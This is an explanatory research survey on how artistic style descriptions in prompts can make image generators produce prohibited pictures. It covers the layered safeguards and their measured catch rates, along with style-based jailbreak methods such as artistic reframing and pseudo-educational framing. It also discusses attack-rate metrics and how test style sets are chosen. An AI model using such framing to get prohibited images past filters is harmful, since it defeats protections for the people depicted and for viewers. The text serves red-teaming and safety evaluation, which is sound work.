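# Artistic style descriptions as adversarial inputs to image generation models

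## What is a style description, and which safeguards does it meet?

An image generator is an AI model that makes pictures from a prompt, which may be text alone or text together with other images. Most prompts contain a subject, which names what the picture should show, and a style description, which sets how it should look, for example like an oil painting, a comic or a grainy photograph. The companies that run image generators prohibit certain pictures, such as sexual images, gore and deceptive images of real people, and put checks around their models to stop them. An adversarial input is one written to make such a system fail. People looking for adversarial prompts at first worked mostly on the subject, often by replacing its sensitive words with milder ones, because the subject seems to contain the harm. *Modifier Unlocked*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, showed that the style description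 can also lead commercial generators to produce prohibited pictures.

### The parts of a prompt

A harmless request might ask for a lighthouse on a rocky headland, in watercolour on rough paper, melancholy, Impressionist, laid out as a railway poster. The lighthouse on its headland is the subject, and the rest is style. "Watercolour" names a medium, the material or technique that the picture imitates. "Rough paper" is a texture and "melancholy" is a mood. "Impressionist" names an artistic movement, though the request could name a single painter instead. "Railway poster" gives an illustrative domain, the kind of publication or use that the picture imitates. Other domains include comic panels and plates in engineering manuals.

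Research papers often call this part of the prompt a "modifier", and some use the word more broadly. Liu and colleagues, for example, also use it for size. They sort modifiers into the categories artist, medium, movement, "flavor" and "trending", which they took from CLIP Interrogator, a tool that examines a picture and suggests modifiers to match it. Mood and illustrative domain don't have their own categories, so they are easy to overlook.

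Vendors divide the prompt in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the subject, composition, style and constraints. Composition, the placing of things within the frame, falls somewhere between subject and style. A style can also affect what the picture contains. Railway posters usually carry lettering, so a user who asks for one may well get words in the picture without requesting them.

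A style description can be a menu choice or a picture instead of typed text. Google (2026) offers ready-made "Style Packs" with its Nano Banana 3 model, which also accepts up to 14 reference images and can copy a style, character or product from them. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* that users of Google's Gemini app can share custom styles with one another.

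### From prompt to picture

Most generators in the research literature are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time. A text encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, splits the prompt into words and pieces of words and turns them into a list of vectors, *c*. The analyst, not the encoder, divides these into subject and style, so the rest of the model receives "lighthouse" and "melancholy" in one list as the same kind of input.

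Generation begins with an image of pure noise. At each step the denoising network takes the current noisy image, the step number and the vectors *c*, and estimates which part of the image is noise. Supplying *c* at every step is what engineers call conditioning. The model then subtracts some of the estimated noise. Liu and colleagues write the step as

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

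Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and the steps count down to $x_0$, the finished picture. The network, with learned weights $\theta$, estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, comes from a fixed schedule that sets how much noise each step removes, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. The last term adds back a little fresh random noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, which is one reason the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

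Conditioning alone tends to follow the prompt rather weakly. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the model exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance scale, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ replaces $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ in the first equation. With $w = 0$ the model ignores the prompt, and with $w = 1$ it uses the ordinary conditioned estimate. Suppose that for one pixel the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $w = 7$ the guided value is 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, so the prompt's effect grows from 0.10 to 0.70. The bracketed term is the effect of the whole prompt, so guidance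 strengthens both the melancholy and the lighthouse.

Many current commercial generators work with a multimodal language model, one that handles both text and images. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, for instance, lists Google's Nano Banana Pro under its other name, Gemini 3 Pro Image, after the language model family it belongs to. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request, can search the web, and develops a basic prompt into a researched picture. In effect, the system rewrites the prompt before drawing, so the image may follow a fuller description than the one the user typed. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) also advertises the use of reference photos and sketches, and edits over several turns. A user might ask for the lighthouse in one message and restyle it three messages later, and a check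 applied only to the latest message would then cover the style but not the subject.

We don't know how closely the two equations fit these products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* outlines the training data but doesn't name the architecture. The equations are reliable for open models such as Stable Diffusion and plausibly apply to some closed ones.

### The safeguards, in order

According to *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), commercial systems combine a classifier that rejects unsafe prompts, a generator whose training discourages prohibited content, and moderation of the finished image. A style description meets these safeguards in that order.

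The prompt filter checks the request before the model makes an image. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two stages, a search for forbidden words and then a classifier meant to assess the prompt's meaning. Style terms such as "watercolour" or "railway poster" will not match a list of forbidden words. OpenAI's filter has changed within a year. It used text classifiers for Images 2.0, whereas OpenAI describes policy checks by a large language model for Images 2.5.

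The next safeguard is the model's own training. Developers can remove explicit material from the training data and train the model to respond to a prohibited request with something permissible. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn such requests into safe pictures where it can.

The image filter checks the picture during or after denoising. OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model trained to apply the company's content policies. It checks the input text and images as well as the generated picture, and can block the picture before the user sees it.

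OpenAI measured how much each layer contributed in Images 2.0, using prompts it designed to draw out violations. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image broke the rules. "Instant" in the table is the ordinary mode, without extra reasoning.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
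| Of those, caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by either layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |

The two filters overlap heavily. In instant mode, the prompt layer added only 60 catches to the image layer's 598. Training also has a large effect, since thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often. But the filters caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, presumably because the blatant ones were already gone. The share of all images that broke the rules and got past both filters was therefore almost the same in the two modes, at 0.87% in instant mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The company used its own prompts and grader and did not break down the results by style, so they show how strong the layers are in general but not how well they work against a style-based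 attack.

Companies keep much about these systems secret. OpenAI publishes the order of its checks and their catch rates, but its two cards omit the wording of the policy checks, the thresholds for blocking, and the data behind the safety model. Liu and colleagues found that most companies disclose nothing about how their filters work, and that even Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion models, does not explain its filters. Because so little is disclosed, Mustafa and colleagues call their diagram of the stages a conceptual abstraction.

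Outsiders have to infer the design of the safeguards from their behaviour. When Liu and colleagues gave DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI generator, prompts with sensitive words, it refused in 2.55 seconds on average. When they replaced those words with milder ones, many requests still failed, but only after 7.43 to 30.34 seconds. They concluded that one filter checks the prompt and another checks the image at various stages of denoising. The long delays are good evidence that some check happens after generation has begun. The evidence for checks at various stages is weaker, because a busy server could also explain the range of delays.

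### Two forms of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules prohibit. In a style-based attack, the style description makes the jailbreak work, and it can do this in two ways.

A style can make an image of a harmless subject objectionable. Liu and colleagues give the example of an ordinary ship that comes out gory. No word in the subject is suspect, so the prompt filter has little to flag.

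A style can also get a prohibited subject past the filters by making the picture look like a legitimate work of art or a teaching aid. Mustafa and colleagues call this artistic reframing when the picture looks like a statue or a classical painting, and pseudo-educational framing when it looks like something such as a scientific diagram.

Evidence for the second form needs more careful interpretation. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the attacker also replaces sensitive words in the subject, so the new wording may contribute to a success along with the style. Separating their effects requires a comparison run with the new wording and no style description. Liu and colleagues also treat the two forms as equally harmful, which is debatable. A sexual image of a real person breaks providers' rules in any medium, but a frightening picture of a ship may not break any provider's rules.

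The attacker in this research has only a customer's access. Liu and colleagues assume someone who can type prompts, pay for a subscription and look at the results, but who cannot see the model's weights or filters and has no training in programming or art. Security researchers call this black-box access. Mustafa and colleagues also rule out automated search, so their attacks need only plain language. Black-box access does not limit the number of attempts, however. Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed their automated system 2,500 calls to the target in a single search, many more than most people would have the patience to make.

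### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Studies of these attacks report two rates that are easily confused. The bypass rate is the share of requests that return any image, harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce prohibited content according to a judge, which is the classifier, model or person that decides whether an image breaks the rules. The bypass rate therefore counts every successful attack, along with many failed ones in which the model returned a harmless image.

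Suppose a tester submits each of 25 prompts four times, making 100 attempts. The system refuses 20 and returns 80 images. The judge finds that 24 of the images, from 12 different prompts, break the rules. Measured over all 100 attempts, the bypass rate is 80% and the attack success rate is 24%. Dividing by the 80 returned images instead would give an attack success rate of 30%. Counting a prompt as successful if any of its images breaks the rules would give 12 out of 25, or 48%.

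A paper could report any of these as the result of the same experiment. Mustafa and colleagues use the last method with four images per prompt in their main comparison, and Kharlapenko and colleagues use it with three. This method suits settings where a determined user can try again, but its results cannot be compared directly with a rate per image. The judge adds further uncertainty because some commonly used automated judges make frequent mistakes.

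The two rates can be far apart in a real system, as they were in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5. OpenAI reports that adversarial prompts to Sunburst, the larger version of the model, led to a safe picture 77.0% of the time, a block 21.9% of the time, and an unsafe picture on the user's screen 1.09% of the time. The bypass rate was therefore about 78%, and the attack success rate was about 1%.

### Current and retired generators

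OpenAI's current image generator dates from 4 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports a volume of 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. Google released Nano Banana 3 on 8 December. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 ranked second on the Arena text-to-image leaderboard in August, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The Chinese models that Artificial Analysis ranks include ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, both from July 2026. Such rankings measure which pictures people prefer, and a model's rank is weak evidence of how many people use it.

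Midjourney and the open-weight model families Stable Diffusion and FLUX also appear repeatedly in the research. Kharlapenko and colleagues left Midjourney out of their tests because it has no public API suited to controlled experiments.

Much of the published evidence concerns models that no longer run. Many studies took DALL·E 3 as their commercial target, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 as shut down in the API on 12 May 2026, after notice on 14 November 2025. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat a DALL·E 3 experiment through OpenAI's API. A separate DALL·E tool inside ChatGPT had until 30 August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. Newer targets are also being retired. OpenAI's later list of retirements gives 1 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-Image-1.5 and 10 February 2027 for GPT-Image-2, the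 model behind Images 2.0 and one of the main targets in the tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues.

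## How does a style description change what a picture shows?

A style description can change what a picture contains because image generators learn styles from example pictures, nearly all of which depict particular subjects. If an artist painted mostly ships, a model that learns the artist's name also learns to associate it with ships. Naming a style can therefore add objects, people or nudity that the user never mentioned.

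### Why styles bring subjects with them

Most of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures on the web and the text that accompanied them. As Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, its early versions trained on more than 2.32 billion pairs of images and English captions. During training, the software adds noise to a picture, and the network estimates that noise with the caption's help. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, write the quantity that training minimises as

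$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of the picture with noise added up to step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is again the network's estimate of the noise, and $c$ now encodes the caption. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples. This number falls only when the estimate improves, so if a word in the caption helps the network predict the sea, training will link the word to the sea, whether a reader would call the word a subject or a style.

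To return to the railway poster with invented figures, suppose that 10% of the training pictures of villages show the sea, but 60% of the railway posters of villages do, because railways advertised seaside resorts. A model that reproduces these proportions will show the sea in 10% of its pictures when asked for a village and in 60% when asked for a village as a railway poster, although neither prompt mentions water.

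Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference. In idealised form, guidance at scale $w$ produces a picture $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x \mid c)^{w}$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under an empty prompt and $p(x \mid c)$ its probability under the user's prompt. If "sea" and "no sea" are the only two outcomes, the odds of sea in the poster at $w = 2$ are

$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^{-1} \times \left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{2} = 19 \times 2.25 \approx 43$$

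This raises the probability from 60% to about 98%. For the plain village, the same calculation raises it from 10% to 19%. Real samplers follow the formula only roughly, but it shows how a feature that tends to appear in the data can appear in almost every output.

Whether the extra sea counts as an error depends on the user. Someone who wants a convincing railway poster may be glad of it, since the usual subjects help make the genre recognisable. Still, software can partly tell style and content apart. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) sorted pictures from Artbreeder, a site where people make art with image generators. A network built to match styles grouped pictures with a similar look, while a more general network grouped them by the objects they showed. Both kinds of information can therefore be measured, but the training formula gives a generator no particular reason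 to keep them separate.

### Mild prompts and unsafe pictures

Schramowski and colleagues assembled the best-known collection of evidence in 2022. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, using 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content, including violence, self-harm and sexual material. For each keyword or phrase, they took the prompts behind the top 250 pictures. Lexica ranks results by how well the picture matches the search, so a prompt could be included without containing any of the keywords. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts, which they named I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts".

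An automated scorer of offensive language rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic. The researchers then made ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two classifiers flagged 39% of the results. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. One of the classifiers tends to flag harmless pictures, and the researchers estimated the false positive rate at roughly 9%. If that estimate is right and the classifiers missed nothing, about a third of the images were inappropriate.

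Ordinary users would see a much lower rate, because the prompts in I2P were selected for having produced pictures that resembled one of the searches. I2P is better evidence that a prompt's wording is a poor guide to what its picture will show. Even that evidence is limited, because a prompt can ask for nudity without using toxic language and so be labeled "not toxic".

In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) compared I2P with a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney and found that the list would have blocked 34% of the prompts. About 1,100 others, or 23% of the collection, passed the list but still had at least a 50% chance of producing a flagged image. Some of these contained misspellings of banned words or words closely related to them, so not every prompt that passed was innocuous.

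Other prompts depended on style. Brack and colleagues identify a "common pattern" of naming artists whose work might count as unsafe in other settings. One prompt, made up of a medium and an artist's name, produced nudity in the vast majority of its images. In a milder case, someone asked for a pizza in the style of several painters and got a disturbing picture. The I2P researchers would count that picture as inappropriate, but a narrower definition of safety would probably allow it.

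There is no good figure for how many I2P prompts name an artist or another style. Brack and colleagues give no number for their "common pattern", and Schramowski and colleagues' word cloud of the collection's most frequent terms can't provide one. A count would be feasible, since *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) used name-recognition software to count artists in 72,980 prompts from Lexica, the gallery that supplied I2P. Zheng and colleagues did something similar with 1.8 million Artbreeder prompts and found a single Russian illustrator named in 208,000 of them, or about 12%. Artist names were a normal part of prompts on that site, though they may be less common elsewhere because Artbreeder attracts people who want to make art.

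### What an artist's name brings in

Wu and colleagues compared how often three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL) produce unsafe images. They used 1,334 prompts likely to produce such images, including 200 from I2P, and made ten images per prompt with each version. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. These rates are approximate, because the checker agreed with human labels on only about 80% of a test sample.

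The case studies are more directly about style. One prompt contained only the name of an artist known for surreal, distorted pencil drawings. Version 1.5 produced nude women, and version 2.1 produced nude women and disturbing close-ups of faces. XL produced pencil drawings without nudity. Another prompt asked for low-poly art, the faceted look of early computer graphics, by a painter known for female figures. The two older versions produced nudes that were not in the low-poly style, while XL used the style. In another example, the older versions exposed the figure even though the prompt asked for clothing.

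These examples illustrate an effect but don't measure its size. Wu and colleagues drew their case studies from prompts on which XL had become safer than 1.5, so the examples overrepresent improvement. They also leave out artists' names that never led to unsafe images, so we can't tell from them what fraction of names lead to nudity.

The outputs show that nudity appears with certain names, but they don't show why. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that the older versions had linked art terms to nude figures instead of to a way of drawing, and that XL improved because its developers added training pictures in many styles. But the developers have not disclosed XL's training data, and its denoising network is about three times as large as its predecessors'. The improvement could come from different training data, the larger network or a filter.

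Version 2.1 is harder to explain, since its developers had filtered adult images out of the training data. The filter may have missed painted nudes. The text encoder is another possible source, because it learns from its own data before the image model is trained. Schramowski and colleagues note that the filtering for version 2.0 did not extend to the encoder. The encoder might therefore have kept an association that the training images no longer supported. In their test of 2.0, the share of flagged images from I2P's sexual prompts fell only from 35% to 29%.

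The experiment that comes closest to tracing outputs back to training data varied nationality, which is part of a picture's subject rather than its style. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the same short, neutral prompt about the body for 50 countries and made 100 images for each. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. They then retrieved the 100 training images closest to each phrase. About 90% of those for Japan were explicit, compared with an average of 22%. This match makes it plausible that the training data caused the difference, and it would be surprising if styles worked differently. Proving it would require training two models the same way, except that one never saw the suspect pairings of style and subject. None of these studies did this.

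### Users who intended no harm

Liu and colleagues turned the link between style and content into a deliberate attack. *ART* (2024) instead starts from the case of a well-meaning user who gets a harmful picture by accident. Its automated tester uses a guide model to suggest changes based on the latest picture and its prompt, and a writer model to rewrite the prompt accordingly. After 50 rounds, detectors discard any prompts that look unsafe in themselves. The tester then makes five images from each remaining prompt and counts a success if any of six image detectors flags at least one of them.

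Over 1,785 prompts per model, covering the same seven kinds of content as I2P, the success rate was 56% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 63% on XL. That seems to contradict the improvement that Wu and colleagues found. Much of the conflict disappears on a closer look at the detectors. Both studies used Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, and on *ART*'s sexual prompts its readings also fell after version 1.5:

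| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ART*: prompts with at least one flagged image, all detectors | 56.3% | 57.9% | 63.3% |
| *ART*: images flagged by the safety checker, sexual prompts only | 7.7% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Wu and colleagues: images flagged by the safety checker, all prompts | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |

Most likely, later versions became safer about nudity but not about other unsafe content. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern by eye. Their violent, hateful and disturbing prompts produced equally unsafe pictures in every version.

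The 56% rate is a poor guide to the risk for a typical user, because the tester was given a harmful category to target and had been trained on mild prompts that produced unsafe pictures. Under the same rules, ordinary photo captions succeeded in only 16 of 255 cases on version 1.5, about 6%, and *ART* attributes those mainly to oversensitive detectors. But such captions rarely name a style, so 6% may be too low for people who include one in their prompts.

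In the study's sample dialogues, the guide model suggests changing lighting, palette and tone to move a picture towards the target category. These suggestions are not measured results. The same lists also propose new subjects and settings, and the writer model's prompts change the subject too, so a tester would have to change the lighting alone to learn what it contributes. Researchers are still studying harm hidden in respectable settings, and the test prompts in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) include scenes framed as art, medical illustration and advertising.

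### The people in the picture

A style might also change the sex, age or skin colour of the people in a picture, but there is little direct evidence of this. Wu and colleagues noticed that their pencil artist's name produced more women than men in all three versions, most strongly in 1.5, but they give no count.

They did count people in a different experiment. For each of ten occupations, they generated 50 images per model version, always asking for a photo, and labelled the faces using classifiers and human reviewers. The number of occupations shown as entirely one sex rose from two in version 1.5 to eight in XL, and the share of men among cooks went from 55% to 100%. Because every picture was a photo, these numbers measure the effect of the subject. Repeating the experiment with the occupation fixed and the medium varied would provide the missing measurement with little extra work.

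Recent studies vary other parts of the prompt. *EmergencyBias* (2026) compared emergency scenes with ordinary ones and found that emergencies made the mix of people less even, especially by gender. Its bias score measures distance from an even split between groups, and averaged 29.4 for gender, 26.9 for age and 24.5 for skin tone across seven models. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that emotion words affect which types of people appear, as well as their facial expressions. It is an open question whether a word like "melancholy" has the same effect when it describes the picture's style rather than the person in it.

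*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) comes closest to testing style. It tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 and found that changes in prompt wording shifted both gender and skin tone. Part of the link between gender and skin tone may come from how the models render faces, with an effect like make-up concentrated where people apply cosmetics. A direct test of style, which is still missing, would also need to account for rendering effects. A sepia photograph changes the colour of every face, so a simple measure of skin tone would wrongly indicate that the people had changed when only the tint had.

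### Style changes as a test for training data

Privacy researchers have used a model's response to a change of style for membership inference, in which an outsider tries to work out whether a particular item was in the model's training data. An artist might want to know this about a painting. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this using only prompts and the pictures the model returns.

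The method starts with the suspect image and its caption, or a machine-written caption if the original is missing. A language model rewrites the caption in three ways, changing the wording, the style but not the subject, or the subject but not the style. The paper's main text describes the second kind as a change in the manner of writing, but the model's instructions, given in the appendix, are to change the artistic style. For example, "a lighthouse on a headland" might become "a watercolour of a lighthouse on a headland".

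The target model then generates ten images from each new caption, and software scores how closely they resemble the suspect image. To reduce the influence of chance, the method averages only the highest scores. It then subtracts the score for the original caption. Suppose the original caption scores 0.80 and the restyled ones 0.78. The difference of −0.02 means the model still produces nearly the same picture, which suggests that the picture was in its training data. A fall from 0.70 to 0.58 would suggest that it was not. The method assumes that a model partly memorises its training pairs, so that many similar captions produce the same image.

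The signal is weak for single images. The method reached an AUC of about 66% to 67% on four versions of Stable Diffusion. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training image scores higher than a randomly chosen image from outside the training set, so guessing would give 50%. When the threshold was set so that no more than 5% of outside images were wrongly flagged, the method identified between 14% and 18% of the training images, which is too few to settle a dispute over one painting.

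It is easier to tell whether a collection of images was in the training data than whether a single image was. For sets of 30 images, all from the training data or all from outside it, the AUC passed 95%. This is expected, since averaging 30 scores would raise an AUC of 66% to about 99% if the scores were independent and followed a bell curve. A photographer with a large portfolio therefore has a better chance of finding out whether their work was used for training than someone with one picture.

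Qi and colleagues also tested the three kinds of rewriting separately and found that each contributed, so the signal comes partly from the model's response to style and partly from its responses to wording and subject. When they made small changes directly to the encoded captions, the model still reproduced training images but no longer reproduced images from outside the training set, which supports the memorisation account.

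The method also beat earlier ones on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. For these tests, the researchers used pictures from a public web collection as the training images and Flickr photos released since the start of 2025 as the non-training images. The results assume that the models were trained on the web pictures, which nobody outside the companies can confirm because the companies have not published lists of their training images.

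## How are styles chosen so that a test covers the range?

Some artists' names in a prompt lead to nudity in the image and others don't, so the result of a safety test depends on which styles the tester tries. A style set is the list of style descriptions that a test uses, and its coverage is how much of the range of possible styles it represents. Nobody has a complete list of styles to measure coverage against, so testers need another way to judge whether their list is broad enough.

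### Why a few familiar styles can miss a weakness

Software that works well on photographs may work badly on drawings. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, correctly identified what a picture showed. CLIP was right for 80.5% of realistic images, 64.3% of clip art, 57.9% of sketches, 54.4% of paintings, 41.6% of infographics and 12.1% of quick drawings. A tester who tried only realistic images, clip art and paintings would have recorded a lowest score of 54.4% and missed the 12.1% on quick drawings.

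People also struggle to recognize doodles, so weaknesses in CLIP don't explain all of that drop. The experiment measured recognition in general, not recognition of unsafe content, but it is still relevant because Stable Diffusion's safety checker and several other detectors rely on CLIP.

Image generators, too, do better with some styles than with others. *OneIG-Bench* (2025), a test of image quality, scored 22 models and variants on 29 styles in three groups: traditional art, media such as crayon and clay, and anime. The score measures how closely the style of each picture matches that of reference pictures. The rankings changed a lot from group to group, as these three models show:

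| Rank among 22 | Traditional | Media | Anime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1st | 1st | 7th |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2nd | joint 14th | 19th |
| Imagen 4 | 17th | joint 2nd | 4th |

Many of the scores are close, so small differences in rank mean little. But a test limited to traditional art would put Stable Diffusion 1.5 far ahead of Imagen 4, and a test limited to anime would reverse their order. A narrow choice of styles could also mislead a safety tester, since a model that hardly responds to a style's name may produce a safe picture only because it failed to draw the style.

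### What coverage could mean

One option is to include at least one style from every category, such as medium, texture, mood and illustrative domain. This is easy to check, but the coverage depends on the choice of categories. *OneIG-Bench* lists impasto, or thickly laid paint, under anime. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Apple system for adjusting how strongly a generator applies a style, lists it under art techniques. Neither source has a category for mood, so a tester could sample every category in both and never try "melancholy".

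A tester can also measure how far apart styles are by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to pictures or text so that similar items get similar numbers. Good coverage would then mean having a test style in every large region of the embedding space. Glaze, a tool that helps artists guard their work against imitation, uses this kind of measurement to find a style unlike the artist's own. It measures the distance from the artist's work to each candidate style and picks at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. Its developers wanted to avoid pairs such as Impressionism and Fauvism, which have different names but can look alike to an untrained eye.

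A style's distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether a model will handle it badly. Maiorca and colleagues calculated the average CLIP distance between each of their 158 test concepts and the concepts they had trained on. These averages ranged from about 0.27 to 0.70, yet the system performed about as well on distant concepts as on near ones. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset and tested it on 33 others. The unfamiliarity of the new images had almost no correlation with CLIP's performance (r = −0.10), but the correlation strengthened to −0.76 when the measure also included the unfamiliarity of the labels. Spreading a style set evenly over an embedding space should remove near-duplicates, but it may not find the styles that models handle badly.

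A test meant to estimate the risk to ordinary users would naturally choose styles by how often people use them. *OneIG-Bench* took its prompts from public web data, user inputs and existing datasets to reflect common needs "rather than rare or specialized contexts". But an attacker can choose a rare style. If one request in 1,000 uses a certain style, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing it.

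The frequency of each style also depends on the source the tester uses. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) assembled an open training set of 103.8 million images and used a model to sort 1.5 million of them into 15 styles. Casual photography dominated. A test with the same mix would consist largely of everyday photographs, but Artbreeder users mostly ask for art.

Finally, a tester can start from styles that have already caused failures, as Liu and colleagues did when they collected modifiers linked to harm. This finds failures quickly, but it can't show how common they are among styles in general, and it is likely to miss weaknesses unlike those already found.

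### Six style sets compared

Published style sets range from 12 styles to 10,000. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest set, which it combines with 15 scenes to make training pictures for models that interpret images.

| Style set | Source of the styles | Size | Unit and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The researchers' own list | 12 | Named styles, each paired with 15 scenes |
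| *OneIG-Bench* | Prompts from the web, users and earlier datasets | 29 | Named styles in three groups |
| Son and colleagues | Suggestions from a multimodal model | 512 | Named styles, with eight pictures of each |
| Maiorca and colleagues | Suggestions from a language model | 776 | Named concepts in ten categories |
| Glaze | WikiArt, an online art collection | 1,119 | Combinations of artist and genre |
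| Zheng and colleagues | Pictures made by Artbreeder users | 10,000 | Clusters of pictures with a similar look |

Nobody built these sets to find unsafe images. *OneIG-Bench* even removed prompts with sensitive content, which makes sense for a test of quality. A red-teamer who borrows one therefore gets coverage that suits a different purpose.

The stated reasons for choosing particular styles are thin. Yang and colleagues write that their combinations ensure diversity, and that "futuristic" and "vintage" cover different periods. They don't explain why they stopped at 12, or why "artistic" is a separate style from "digital art" and "concept art", which it would seem to include. They made 700 images for 180 combinations, or about four each. Mood varies little across their set because they wanted every picture to look threatening. For none of the six sets is there a justification that covers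 medium, texture, mood and illustrative domain together.

A long list can also contain fewer styles than its length suggests. Of the 776 concepts that Maiorca and colleagues used, 124 are settings, such as a lighthouse, an airport or a library, which are subjects rather than styles. Removing them leaves 652, and some of those overlap. "Mannerism" and "psychedelic" each appear in two categories, art deco appears as a movement, an era and a kind of poster, and "dry-brush" and "dry-brush-technique" are both listed. The 64 illustration styles include botanical drawings and maps but no medical diagrams.

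Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem of names by starting from pictures. They used a neural network to turn 6.8 million images from about 95,000 users into style embeddings, then grouped the embeddings into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they compared eight values between 50 and 20,000 by silhouette score, which is high when members of a cluster are close to one another and far from other clusters. The score peaked at 10,000, but they tried nothing between 10,000 and 20,000.

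This method can find styles that have no name, including mixtures that users discovered by trial and error. But many of the clusters lie close together, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 made three-quarters of the images, so the set mainly reflects what one old model can draw. A tester also can't type an unnamed style into a prompt, but can supply a sample picture as a style reference or use a small add-on that teaches a model the style. Zheng and colleagues released 100 of these add-ons.

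### Whose styles are on the list?

Western art dominates the lists of named styles. Ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock tradition, is the only Asian movement among the 47 that Maiorca and colleagues include. Of their 61 individual artists, eight are Japanese and nearly all the others are European or American. Their historical periods include the Edwardian era and the Jazz Age but no Chinese dynasty or Mughal court. *OneIG-Bench* is slightly less Western, with Chinese ink painting and ukiyo-e among its 13 traditional styles. Zheng and colleagues criticise ArtBench-10, an earlier art dataset with ten classes, for favouring North American, European and East Asian work and leaving out digital and modern art.

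The pictures that models are trained on can have a similar slant. When Aubin and colleagues checked about 5 million images from their training set, European and North American contexts dominated. It isn't clear how this affects safety, and only a test that includes underrepresented styles could show it. A model trained on few Mughal miniatures might produce an ordinary picture or a stereotype when asked for one. A filter with the same gap in its training might also misclassify the result.

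Lists of famous artists can also miss the names that people type. The Apple list of 61 artists doesn't include Ilya Kuvshinov, the Russian illustrator who appears in about 12% of the Artbreeder prompts, or Akihiko Yoshida, a Japanese video game artist whom Zheng and colleagues found in 81,000 prompts. A language model asked for important artists will probably name people from art history, while users of image generators often want something closer to game art.

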